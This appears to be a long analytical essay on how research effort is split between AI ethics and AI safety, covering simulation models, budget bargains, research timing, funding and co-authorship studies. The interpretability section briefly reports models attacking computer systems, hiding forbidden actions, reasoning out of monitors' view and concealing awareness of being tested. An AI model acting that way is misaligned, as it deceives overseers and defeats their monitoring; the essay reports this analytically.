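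Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, obtained the original program and found mistakes in two of the three search rules. According to the published description, controls should walk more or less straight across flat ground, but in the program they stood still 98% of the time. Much of the apparent benefit of diversity had therefore come from comparing it with a faulty control. Ten controls had needed an average of 6,075 steps to find both hills. Alexander and colleagues found that ten scientists who wandered at random until they reached a hill needed 249, and ten who walked in a straight line, ignoring the hills, needed 1,855.

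Alexander and colleagues agree that dividing intellectual labour avoids needless repetition and makes use of different talents. They object only to the claim that the landscape model gives a further reason to divide it. They also tried more rugged landscapes with many hills, where learning from other scientists helped only in particular circumstances, which scientists may have no way of recognising.

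Others have tried to repair or rebuild the model. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* reproduced the 2009 results in another programming language, but small changes to the simulated scientists' rules changed the outcome in important ways. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the result that everybody should be an explorer to implausible modelling choices. In Thoma's version, explorers and followers benefit from each other, but only under certain conditions.

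*Scientific discovery in a model-centric framework* (Devezer, Nardin and colleagues, 2018) simulates scientists looking for the statistical model that generated some data, out of 14 candidates. Some scientists make small changes to the current consensus, some add complications to it, some ignore it and some repeat the last experiment. Those who ignore the consensus speed up the discovery of the true model. But the community may also want to keep the true model once it has found it, and to get results that others can reproduce. An equal mixture of the four types did best across these three aims together.

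Together, these simulations give only weak support for diversity, because their results depend on rules that nobody can check against real scientists. *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) still cites the 2009 model as part of its evidence that diverse teams of AI agents will make deeper discoveries than a single powerful agent. That conclusion may be right, but Kitcher's argument is a better basis for it, since his argument requires only diminishing returns and some doubt about which method works.

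Kitcher and the landscape modellers study what scientists choose to do, while O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, studies which scientists leave successors. In the model, 100 labs earn credit for successful projects. Each round, an old lab closes and a student from a lab with a lot of credit founds a new one. Conservative labs succeed 80% of the time and earn one unit of credit per success. Risk-taking labs earn 2 to 20 units per success but succeed far less often. In one version, more than a fifth of them have no chance of success, and even the best succeed only 38% of the time.

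O'Connor found that fierce competition for jobs can by itself favour risk-taking labs, because the few that succeed do so spectacularly and place more students than anyone else. But these successes are hard to repeat, because a supervisor's good idea is harder to pass on to a student than a routine project. When students of risk-takers have to start from scratch, selection favours cautious labs.

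O'Connor offers this as a way science could become conservative, not as proof that it has. Still, it exposes a weakness in relying on credit. The prospect of a prize may draw 12 people to a neglected method today, but if their students can't get results from it, the method dies out with those 12. O'Connor mentions Adrian Currie's argument that the study of existential risk needs especially innovative methods. If so, a funder who wants those methods to survive should probably plan to support the students as well.

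### When the goals differ

All these models leave out what the AI ethics and AI safety communities disagree about. Kitcher's general definition of the problem allows scientists to have different goals, but he then assumes for simplicity that they share one, and says the problem "only becomes more complicated" without this assumption. Weisberg and Muldoon likewise require everyone working on a topic to judge what is important in nearly the same way.

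This is often roughly true within one community. Two safety researchers who want to catch deceptive models can treat interpretability and debate as Kitcher's two methods, and each should be pleased if the other's works. But if one researcher wants to stop hiring software from rejecting qualified women and another wants to prevent human extinction, a success for one doesn't solve the other's problem. Near-term and long-term work are therefore not hedges for each other, as the weaker method is for the stronger one in Kitcher's example.

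Dividing the work can still be justified, but as a bargain between camps. Suppose two camps share a research budget and spend a share x of it on long-term work, which produces a benefit of √x. The rest goes to near-term work, which produces a benefit of √(1−x). The square roots represent diminishing returns, so a quarter of the budget produces half the benefit that the whole budget would. One camp gives the long-term benefit a weight of 0.8 and the near-term benefit a weight of 0.2. The other camp reverses these weights.

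If the first camp had full control, it would spend 94% of the budget on long-term work and still leave 6% for near-term work, since the first few near-term projects are so productive. The second camp would reverse those shares. With an even split, each camp gets 86% of what it would get under its own ideal budget. If they instead fought for full control with even odds, the winner would get 100% and the loser 47%, so each camp could expect 74% on average. Both should therefore prefer the even split, even though they still disagree about priorities.

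Even if each camp placed no value on the other's work, an even split would give each 71% of its best outcome, compared with an average of 50% from a fight. A real fight would also use up time and reputation, which the calculation leaves out, so the bargain looks even better in practice.

The advantage of splitting the money depends heavily on diminishing returns. If each extra dollar achieved as much as the last one, an even split and an even-odds fight would both give each camp 62.5% on average, and the advantage would vanish. If returns increased, so that benefits grew with the square of the money, the split would give each camp only 31%, while the fight would still give 62.5% on average. This is the critical-mass problem again, in which two half-sized programmes are both too small to achieve anything. In that case the camps might do better to avoid the fight by taking turns or tossing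 a coin.

Nobody has measured the returns to additional work in AI safety research, and they probably vary. Researchers will learn less from the tenth audit of the same hiring system than from the first. In a new branch of mathematics with three people in it, a fourth person may add more than the third did.

The work also has to be separable. A university can hire a fairness auditor and an interpretability researcher without either getting in the other's way. But a legislature that requires licences for models above a certain amount of computing power has to choose one threshold, and the name of a field or the agenda of a summit is about as hard to divide. The same people can therefore keep a bargain over research posts while they quarrel over a bill. Some work doesn't need to be divided. A remedy for flattery that worked on both current and later models would serve both camps, and they would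 get more out of one budget than the example allows.

An even split also requires roughly equal power. A camp that expects to win the fight more than 73% of the time would rather fight than accept half. The camps can still reach a bargain, but the stronger one will want more than half. Suppose the long-term camp has an 80% chance of winning. A budget with 77% for long-term work would give it 97% of its best outcome, compared with an average of 89% from a fight. The weaker camp would also do better, getting 68% of its best outcome instead of 58%.

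Confidence can be a bigger obstacle to a deal than strength. If both camps believe they have a 75% chance of winning, both will refuse an even split, and at least one of them is wrong. People who talk mainly to their own side may be especially prone to overconfidence, and most joint papers in AI safety research are collaborations within one community.

Finally, each camp has to trust that the split will last. A camp that accepts half the budget may fear that the other will later seize all of it. With the numbers above, a 32% chance of this is enough to make fighting immediately look better than splitting. A funder can reduce this fear by fixing the shares for several years. That is harder when the total budget changes quickly, because a camp can honor the agreed split of the existing budget and still take all the new money.

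### What to do early and what to do late

People can also divide work over time. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) argues that an hour of work can be worth far more in one decade than another, and that the best time depends on the kind of work.

Ord, a philosopher, starts with a reason to wait, which he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to predict what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on one way to make AI safe may find that the danger lay elsewhere, that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Research on a specific danger is therefore worth more when the danger is close.

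Other work is more valuable when done early. If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, it is better to find out in the first year than in the twentieth. Skills and efficient organisations are useful for longer if people build them sooner. Growth compounds, and Ord thinks an extra hour spent on recruitment early on could well produce a hundred hours of work later, although he warns that fast growth can also change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse.

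Ord is less sure about another reason to start early, which he calls serial depth. Builders can't put up the tenth storey of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are. If safety research has many stages that must be done in order, a large workforce that arrives at the last minute can't compensate for the late start. He doesn't know how long the sequence is, and the examples he knows from business span a couple of years at most.

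He advised concentrating on direction, skills and growth for the next decade and leaving most research on specific dangers for later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the value it would have later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He made exceptions for early technical research needed to find out whether a risk is real, to win academic respect, or to keep a movement from becoming so abstract that people leave.

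Ord's advice depends on a forecast. He used a survey of 174 experts, whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, while the leading AI researchers among them said 2050. That gave him 25 to 35 years, of which between a third and half have now passed. The recent expert panel's median of 2050, for a somewhat different and probably harder milestone, leaves 24 years, almost as many as Ord thought he had in 2014. Somebody who accepts that date could repeat much of his advice today. If Christiano's three years is right, the time for recruiting students is over and nearly everyone should be working on specific dangers.

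A single researcher has to pick one of these plans, but a community can pursue several. In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody has enough evidence to pin down when AI will transform the world, and that this uncertainty matters even more for the community's combined portfolio than for one person's plans. This is Kitcher's argument applied to dates instead of methods. Some people can prepare for 2029 and others for 2050, and the work of those who turn out to be wrong will still have been a reasonable use of labour.

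### Interpretability changes course

Ord's argument can be compared with a recent decision at Anthropic, where the interpretability team had for years had the long-term aim of fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on December 3 that the team's priorities had shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on work it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, alongside some basic science.

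The team still worries about what highly capable models might do, so this is not a move from long-term to near-term work in the previous section's sense. The change is in how long the work takes to produce results.

Two of Lindsey's reasons fit Ord's account well. First, Anthropic's models and others have recently attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so there are now incidents to investigate. Second, people could once learn a good deal from a model's written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at thinking this way than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody in 2014 could have designed research around these particular problems, which have become clear as the danger has come closer.

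The new tools are also quite different from what the older programme was trying to build. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one from Anthropic. A copy of the language model receives a snapshot of the original's internal activity, a long list of numbers, and describes it in words. A second copy tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train both copies together, and the second can succeed only if the description carries real information. When they applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they found cases where the model believed it was in a test but didn't mention this. The training doesn't directly reward a description for being true, so they checked such findings with other methods. Lindsey says that Anthropic now runs monitors based on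 such tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

The tool works without a full account of the network's mechanisms. Ord had warned that later inventions might make early work unnecessary, and this looks like an example. But Anthropic had an experienced team when it needed one, and the older work may have helped in ways Ord also described, by attracting people to the subject and giving them years of practice.

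The change has other possible explanations. Lindsey says that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, so the team might have made it even if the danger had still seemed far away. A company that sells models also has commercial reasons to want working monitors soon. The decision is consistent with Ord's argument, but it doesn't show that the timing was right.

It also raises Kitcher's problem. A year before Anthropic's move, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar one at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Both teams may have been right about where their next hour of work would do the most good. But if everyone in the field makes the same judgement, nobody will be left on the older programme, as with the chemists who all chose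 X-rays.

So far this hasn't happened. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026), of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the older programme has much better prospects than people think. Many researchers had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons arbitrarily, so they trained a second model to untangle the first and studied the second instead. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence. In the image model that had seemed the clearest case, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. With ordinary improvements to the design, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100% of them are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis.

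If it is right, it supports Ord on one point, because researchers would have spent years untangling networks that were not very tangled, the kind of mistake nearsightedness causes. But it would also make the recent departures look unlucky, because two of the largest teams would have turned away from a full explanation shortly before it became feasible. A field in that situation benefits from a minority that keeps working on the approach others have left.

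The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. An acquisition could give this minority approach far more computing power, but it could also put its researchers under an employer with urgent monitoring problems of its own. If they moved to those problems too, the field would lose its hedge, even though each company's choice was defensible.

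## Whether attention to one kind of risk takes from the other

The bargain in the previous section assumed that both camps draw on one budget. Many critics of existential-risk research make the same assumption about more than money, and call that research a distraction. Their argument has three premises:

1. Attention, money, talent and policymakers' time are finite.
2. Talk of existential risk uses up some of each.
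3. Whatever it uses up would otherwise have gone to harms that AI causes now.

If all three premises are true, talk of existential risk leaves less attention for present harms. Almost nobody disputes the first, and the second is hard to deny. The third is much less secure, because a dollar spent on preventing extinction might otherwise have gone to malaria nets rather than to work on AI's present harms.

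The word "distraction" also implies a judgement that present harms deserved the resources more. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% could accept all three premises and welcome the conclusion.

### The case for calling it a distraction

Much of the argument's force comes from the fact that present harms fall disproportionately on marginalised communities. Roytburg and Miller call it "deferred justice" when these communities have to wait until somebody has dealt with a speculative future danger. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* applies the point to whole countries. It accepts that existential risks deserve some concern, but objects when wealthy groups in the global North rank them first, "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". One of its examples is Kenya, which had misinformation wars before large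 language models existed.

Some critics add that the distraction benefits AI companies. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares them with the cigarette companies of the 1950s, which responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives instead talk about future catastrophe, which makes present harms look small and the companies look like the only people who can control what they have created.

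Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. In March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them observed it. That September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

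This sequence fits the theory, but it would also fit ordinary lobbying by companies that disliked the Act. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, point out that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually dominated policy discussions while downplaying their dangers. They think it would be risky for a company to emphasize the dangers of its products, since frightened politicians might regulate more. Kayser-Bril could reply that the companies are inviting rules for products that don't exist yet, which wouldn't affect their business today. That would explain the strategy but wouldn't show that it worked.

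Swoboda and colleagues also examine the claim, which they attribute to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, that talk of doom feeds investment in AI. Funding for generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They judge the distraction argument largely unsupported, though they concede that some trade-offs may exist. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so they have a stake in the debate. They also put the burden of proof on the critics, which is fair for a causal claim, but a lack of evidence counts for less when few people have looked for it.

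### Two charges from the other side

Some people who worry about extinction make the reverse argument, that present harms draw attention away from future catastrophe. They argue that present harms have victims who can testify, sue and vote, while a future catastrophe has none until it is too late, so politicians have more reason to act on deepfakes than on loss of control. Preparation for a catastrophe is then neglected, and it can't wait if humanity gets only one chance to handle a superintelligence correctly, as Swoboda and colleagues think likely. Campaigners who want to start from present harms concede part of this. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, warn that public pressure might achieve only shallow measures, such as age limits for chatbots.

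This reverse charge rests on the same three premises, with the two kinds of risk swapped, so it has the same weak point. If the communities draw on separate resources, neither takes much from the other.

The second charge, which Roytburg and Miller call the scoping argument, is that ethics recommendations are hard to carry out. An engineer who hears a call for "justice" or "inclusivity" may not know what to change in a model or its training. Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is harsher. He calls the principles in AI guidelines meaningless because their terms are contested, isolated because the industry largely ignores ethics, and toothless because breaking them has no consequences. If ethics work really achieved so little, moving money away from it would do the public little harm, even if all three premises of the distraction argument were true.

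But Munn criticizes principles and codes of conduct, which are only part of what AI ethics researchers produce. An audit that compares a hiring system's error rates for men and women gives an engineer something definite to fix. Other remedies are outside the software, such as a right of appeal for rejected applicants, which a legislature can enact. The AI safety community has vague aims too, such as "make the system share human values", which is at least as hard to program as "make it just".

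### Public concern

Researchers have tested concern more directly than any other resource. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) report three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

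Each participant in the main treatment groups read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read headlines that presented AI as an existential threat, another read about its immediate harms, and a third read about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times to keep the style consistent across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be.

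The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings, compared with no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some will seem to be confirmed by chance. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after an adjustment for the number of tests.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
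| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| The same (1 to 10) | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of existential harm, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In Study 1 they also raised the rating for immediate harm. The only result that suggests distraction is a fall of 0.42 points in Study 2 in how significant people thought immediate harms would be. This fall narrowly missed statistical significance after the adjustment (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger Study 3. The range of plausible effects in Study 3, calculated from the published p-value, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so an effect as large as the one in Study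 2 is unlikely.

Participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms include human extinction. The ten-point scale may partly explain this, since someone who rates job losses an 8 can rate extinction only two points higher.

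This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but it is weaker evidence about attention. The questionnaire reminded everyone of immediate harms by asking about them, whereas a newspaper that runs a story about extinction may drop one about a welfare algorithm. Participants could also raise their ratings of both kinds of risk, but a ministry can't spend the same money on both. And an experiment in which people read five headlines once can't show what years of coverage do to research budgets or legislatures, where a small number of specialists make most of the decisions. Hoes is suitably careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying only that talking about distant dangers doesn't "automatically" make people less alert to current ones.

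It is still unclear whether attention to immediate harms lowers concern about extinction. One group read about immediate harms, but the article gives no effect size for their concern about extinction.

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues made 1,063 Americans choose between messages about AI. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. The messages came from a set of 18 on six themes. Messages about jobs did best on average, and messages about children also did well. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups. Among people aged 18 to 24, they came fourth of six.

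Trippenbach and colleagues are campaigners. Two of them work at the Seismic Foundation, and they want to mobilise the public behind rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk. They have an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious interest in finding that extinction doesn't, which makes that result more believable. But the method ranks the themes, so one has to come last even if every message is persuasive, and people who say they would sign a petition often don't. Each theme also had three messages, so one bad message can lower a theme's average, as a line about an AI therapist did for mental health.

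If warnings of extinction move the public so little, they are unlikely to take much public concern away from anything else. The result gives more support to the opposite charge, that attention to other harms takes away from concern about extinction, since people who worry about extinction are now advising each other to talk about jobs and children.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after well-publicised warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the news covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. They admit that search data are volatile, but here a present harm seems to have drawn attention to AI rules in general rather than taken it away.

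### Money

In 2023, soon after a series of public warnings about extinction, Erich Grunewald made the first attempt to track where money and attention were going. He found few signs that the warnings had hurt work on present harms. As Swoboda and colleagues report, Google searches suggested that interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown, and ethics organisations were still receiving grants. Policymakers were also still addressing present harms, with the Biden administration's executive order on AI covering bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses.

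Grunewald's analysis ruled out a sudden collapse in support for ethics work, but not a slower loss. Foundations often take months to decide on a grant, so some of the money that arrived in 2023 may have been approved earlier. Interest in AI generally was also rising after ChatGPT, so interest in ethics might have risen faster without the warnings.

The sums are now much larger. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. The foundation committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders whose expected giving for 2026 totals about $1.85 billion, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. Many of these figures are best guesses, and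 some money is counted twice because funders give to one another.

On the other side, the MacArthur Foundation and nine other foundations, including Ford, Mellon and the Omidyar Network, announced Humanity AI in 2025 and promised $500 million over five years for work on democracy, education, culture, labour and security. According to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026), the shared fund gave $8 million to its first grantees in May 2026 and set aside $10 million for an open call. The partners also make their own grants.

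Humanity AI's budget of $100 million a year is about one eighteenth of the safety funders' combined budget for 2026. This comparison is rough, because Humanity AI supports artists and schools as well as AI ethics research, and ethics researchers can also get money from universities and government grants. But no plausible correction for these differences would make the two sides' funding equal.

The size of this gap alone doesn't show that one side took the other's money. None of the ten foundations is on Manifund's list or among the principal supporters named in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), an announcement by a safety research organisation. The two groups of funders also use different criteria. Coefficient's call for new safety organisations automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, while Humanity AI's open call, according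 to Siegel Family Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, gives priority to organisations led by the communities closest to AI's effects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding, but also observe that the communities prioritise different funding sources. To the extent that they do, premise three is false for money.

Without its AI programme, Coefficient would more probably have spent its AI safety money on causes such as malaria prevention than on audits of hiring software. AI safety is one of a dozen causes it supports. Coefficient grew out of a partnership with the charity evaluator GiveWell, and it still gives to the Against Malaria Foundation.

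Some funders support both kinds of work. Manifund reports that the OpenAI Foundation's AI safety programme, on which it expects to spend $250 million in 2026, covers AI's effects on young people. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money goes mostly to reducing existential risk, recommended about $8 million of its $63 million main round through its Fairness track. In the other direction, the MacArthur Foundation gave $2 million to the AI Now Institute, a critic of the industry, for work on national security and AI. A funder that supports both kinds of work has to choose which gets any additional money, and so does a government that pays for AI research from a single budget.

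### People, conference places and legislators' time

Safety funding can draw researchers away from ethics even if the money was never in an ethics budget. Someone who can measure bias in a language model can usually learn to measure deception in one, and a billion dollars a year pays for many salaries. Coefficient also funds training, mentorship and career advice. This is a more plausible way for safety to crowd out ethics than a direct transfer of grants. How much it matters depends on how many recruits would otherwise have worked in ethics, for example by auditing advertising software rather than building it.

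Conference places are more obviously scarce, because both communities send papers to the same machine-learning conferences. In Silva and Oduro's figures, given earlier, safety's share of accepted papers at ten conferences overtakes that of ethics by 2025. But going by the same figures, these conferences also grew from about 7,000 papers a year to about 20,000. When the total nearly triples, a subject can lose share without having fewer papers accepted. Keynotes, prizes and experienced reviewers probably haven't tripled, so premise three looks much stronger for them.

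The argument that attention to one kind of risk takes from the other is strongest for legislators. A committee has a limited number of hearings, and an aide who spends a month on licences for advanced models can't spend it on software used in hiring. Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023 emphasized existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues defend this by arguing that international meetings should deal with global problems, much as climate summits give priority to warming over local air pollution. That defence is only partly convincing, since companies also sell biased software across borders.

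California's record in 2024 suggests that attention to catastrophic risk did not keep the state from acting on present harms. Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised systems. But the vetoed bill had taken up legislators' time, and the record doesn't show how they would otherwise have used it. A better test would compare how many hearings and staff hours went to discrimination before and after a legislature began considering extinction risk.

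### Where the concerns help each other, and where they compete

Legislators can make better use of limited time by passing rules that address both kinds of risk. Trippenbach and colleagues list several such rules that public anger over suicides linked to chatbots might produce, including safety tests before release, independent audits, liability and whistleblower protection. They compare this to how worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy security merged into environmental policy.

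Audits are perhaps the clearest example of how work on one kind of risk can help with the other. An outside auditor needs access to the model and the company's records, and a legal right to report the findings. Once a law provides these, one auditor can check whether the model treats Black patients worse and another can check whether it helps people make weapons. Most of the political effort goes into getting access, which the two communities can do together.

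Incident reporting works in much the same way if the law defines an incident broadly. With a shared register, investigators could learn that a fault in a hospital's system has also appeared at a power company. If only mass casualties count as incidents, harm to the hospital's patients goes unrecorded, and investigators lose an early warning about the power company.

Liability does more to reduce present-day harms than existential risk. It gives a company a reason to test its hiring software, because rejected applicants can sue. Nobody could sue after human extinction, so liability can reduce existential risk only indirectly, by making developers more careful about smaller accidents.

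Other decisions do set the concerns against each other. One is whether developers may publish the weights of a powerful model, the numbers needed to run and modify it. Open weights let independent researchers look for bias without a company's permission, let small communities adapt a model to their own language, and reduce the power held by a few firms. They also let malicious users remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the weights after publishing them. Legislators can reduce the conflict by allowing open weights below some level of capability. Above that level they have to choose, and a person who fears concentrated corporate power may choose differently from one who fears an engineered pandemic.

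Technical remedies can also compete. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from training data, which might be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but almost useless against some existential risks.

The scope of a government safety institute is another source of real conflict, which governments have reopened by renaming some of these institutes. If an institute assigns 90 of its 100 testers to cyberattacks and loss of control, it has ten left for discrimination. A bigger budget would help only if the government also widened the mandate. The choice affects companies too, since they are likely to put most of their own testing into the failures they expect the institute to look for.

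## How separate the groups are in published research

Joint audits and incident registers depend on people from both communities working together. Roytburg and Miller studied how often the two communities already write papers together, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied how authors discuss the other field in their papers. Both studies found little contact, though the amount depends heavily on how one counts it.

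### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Four cover AI and machine learning in general, five cover language processing, and three specialise in ethics or safety. They left out preprints, partly because many later appear at a conference and would be counted twice.

Most of these papers concern neither ethics nor safety. To find the relevant ones, Roytburg and Miller listed 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics terms, such as "algorithmic bias", and kept every paper that used at least one. They tried this filter on 225 papers whose subject they already knew. It found 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also let through many irrelevant ones. They therefore had a language model read the titles and abstracts of the 11,831 papers that passed, and keep those whose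 main contribution was to safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions; one agreed with 109 and the other with 113. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

Roytburg and Miller also used the two lists of terms to label each paper as pure safety if it had only safety terms, pure ethics if it had only ethics terms, and mixed if it had both. An author's label combines the scores of all their papers. Roytburg and Miller then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who had written a paper together.

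In the network Roytburg and Miller study, 83.1% of ties connect people in the same group. They use this percentage to measure homophily, the tendency to form ties with similar people. Of the ties that involve a safety researcher, 73.5% lead to another safety researcher. The figure for ethics researchers is 68.2%.

The overall figure of 83% is higher than the figure for either group because each cross-group tie counts against both groups but only once in the total. The three percentages imply that, of every 100 ties, about 47 connect two safety researchers, 36 connect two ethics researchers and 17 cross between the groups, so 83 stay within a group. The safety figure leaves out the 36 ties between ethics researchers, so it is about 47 out of 64. The ethics figure leaves out the 47 ties between safety researchers, so it is about 36 out of 53. Each group's own figure, 74% for safety and 68%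 for ethics, is therefore a better measure of how inward-looking its collaborations are than the overall 83%.

Researchers still co-author mostly within their own group. Of every 100 co-author ties, 17 cross between groups. If people chose co-authors without regard to group, about 49 would, because the groups have similar numbers of ties.

### Half of the regular authors use both vocabularies

Of the 4,564 authors in the network, 1,233 are pure safety, 1,003 are pure ethics and 2,328 (51%) are mixed. Roytburg and Miller left out people with only one paper in the collection, of whom 9% are mixed. Just over half of the people who published more than once have therefore used terms from both lists, though often in separate papers, since only 9.5% of papers are mixed.

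This makes the headline figure hard to interpret. Under the labelling rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author cannot have written a paper together, because their joint paper would contain a term from at least one list, and then at least one of them would not be pure. If Roytburg and Miller had counted only pure authors, homophily would have been 100% by definition.

All 17 cross-group ties must therefore involve mixed authors. The three published percentages are also exactly consistent with a network of only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller probably assigned each mixed author to whichever side their papers leaned towards. They describe the 83.1% as ties between authors "exclusively focused on either safety or ethics", which can't be right if half the authors are mixed. Under that assignment, 83% of ties join people who lean the same way. Someone with six safety papers and four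 ethics papers would count as a safety researcher, and a paper they wrote with another safety researcher would count as evidence of insularity.

Roytburg and Miller have since published their code and data, so someone could repeat the calculation with mixed authors as a third group. That might well lower the headline figure, but it would not disprove the separation.

The labels also come from the same papers as the ties, so two people whose only papers in the collection are ones they wrote together automatically get the same score, whatever they think of the other community. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, and found that the real network had far more same-group ties than the shuffled ones. But shuffling also breaks the automatic connection between co-authors' labels, so it can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from that connection.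 A better test would label co-authors using only the papers they wrote separately, or by where they trained.

The lists of terms are also only a rough guide to which community a researcher belongs to. The safety list includes "explainability", "testing" and "validation", which ethics researchers use too, so a fairness researcher who mentions validation in an abstract is counted as closer to safety even if they have never met anyone from that community. Roytburg and Miller also told the language model to accept any new method for making language models produce less harmful content as safety research, but many engineers who do such work have no particular fear of losing control of AI. The study therefore measures separation between topics better than separation between communities, and it could understate a social divide as easily as exaggerate one.

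Roytburg and Miller also built a network in which two papers are linked if they share an author, and it suggests that individuals move between safety and ethics fairly often. Only 71.2% of the links stay within a group. For safety papers the figure is 46.5%, so more than half of their links are to ethics papers. Researchers seem more willing to write about the other group's subject than to write with someone from that group.

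### Steps between researchers

Two researchers who have never written a paper together may still share a co-author, which puts them two steps apart in the co-authorship network. Roytburg and Miller found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher are within five steps of each other. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the average was 21.5%. They conclude that something in the network's structure impedes collaboration between the groups.

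The full results, which appear in the December 2025 version of the paper, make this less clear.

| Steps | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 3 | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Within 5 | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| Within 7 | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Within both five and seven steps, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be connected to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Two safety researchers are the most likely to be connected at every distance, probably because safety research has larger teams or more people who work with many partners. If so, a low connection rate between the two groups could partly reflect how sparsely connected ethics researchers are, even to one another.

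Mixed pairs, with one researcher from each group, are the least connected only within three steps. Roytburg and Miller find that they are less connected than the average for the two groups by 1.4 percentage points within three steps, 2.4 within five and 1.0 within seven, though the last gap is not statistically significant. So researchers are somewhat less likely to have close connections in the other group, but the difference fades with distance. Most pairs are far apart in any case. Even among safety researchers, more than three quarters of pairs are not within five steps.

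### A few well-connected people

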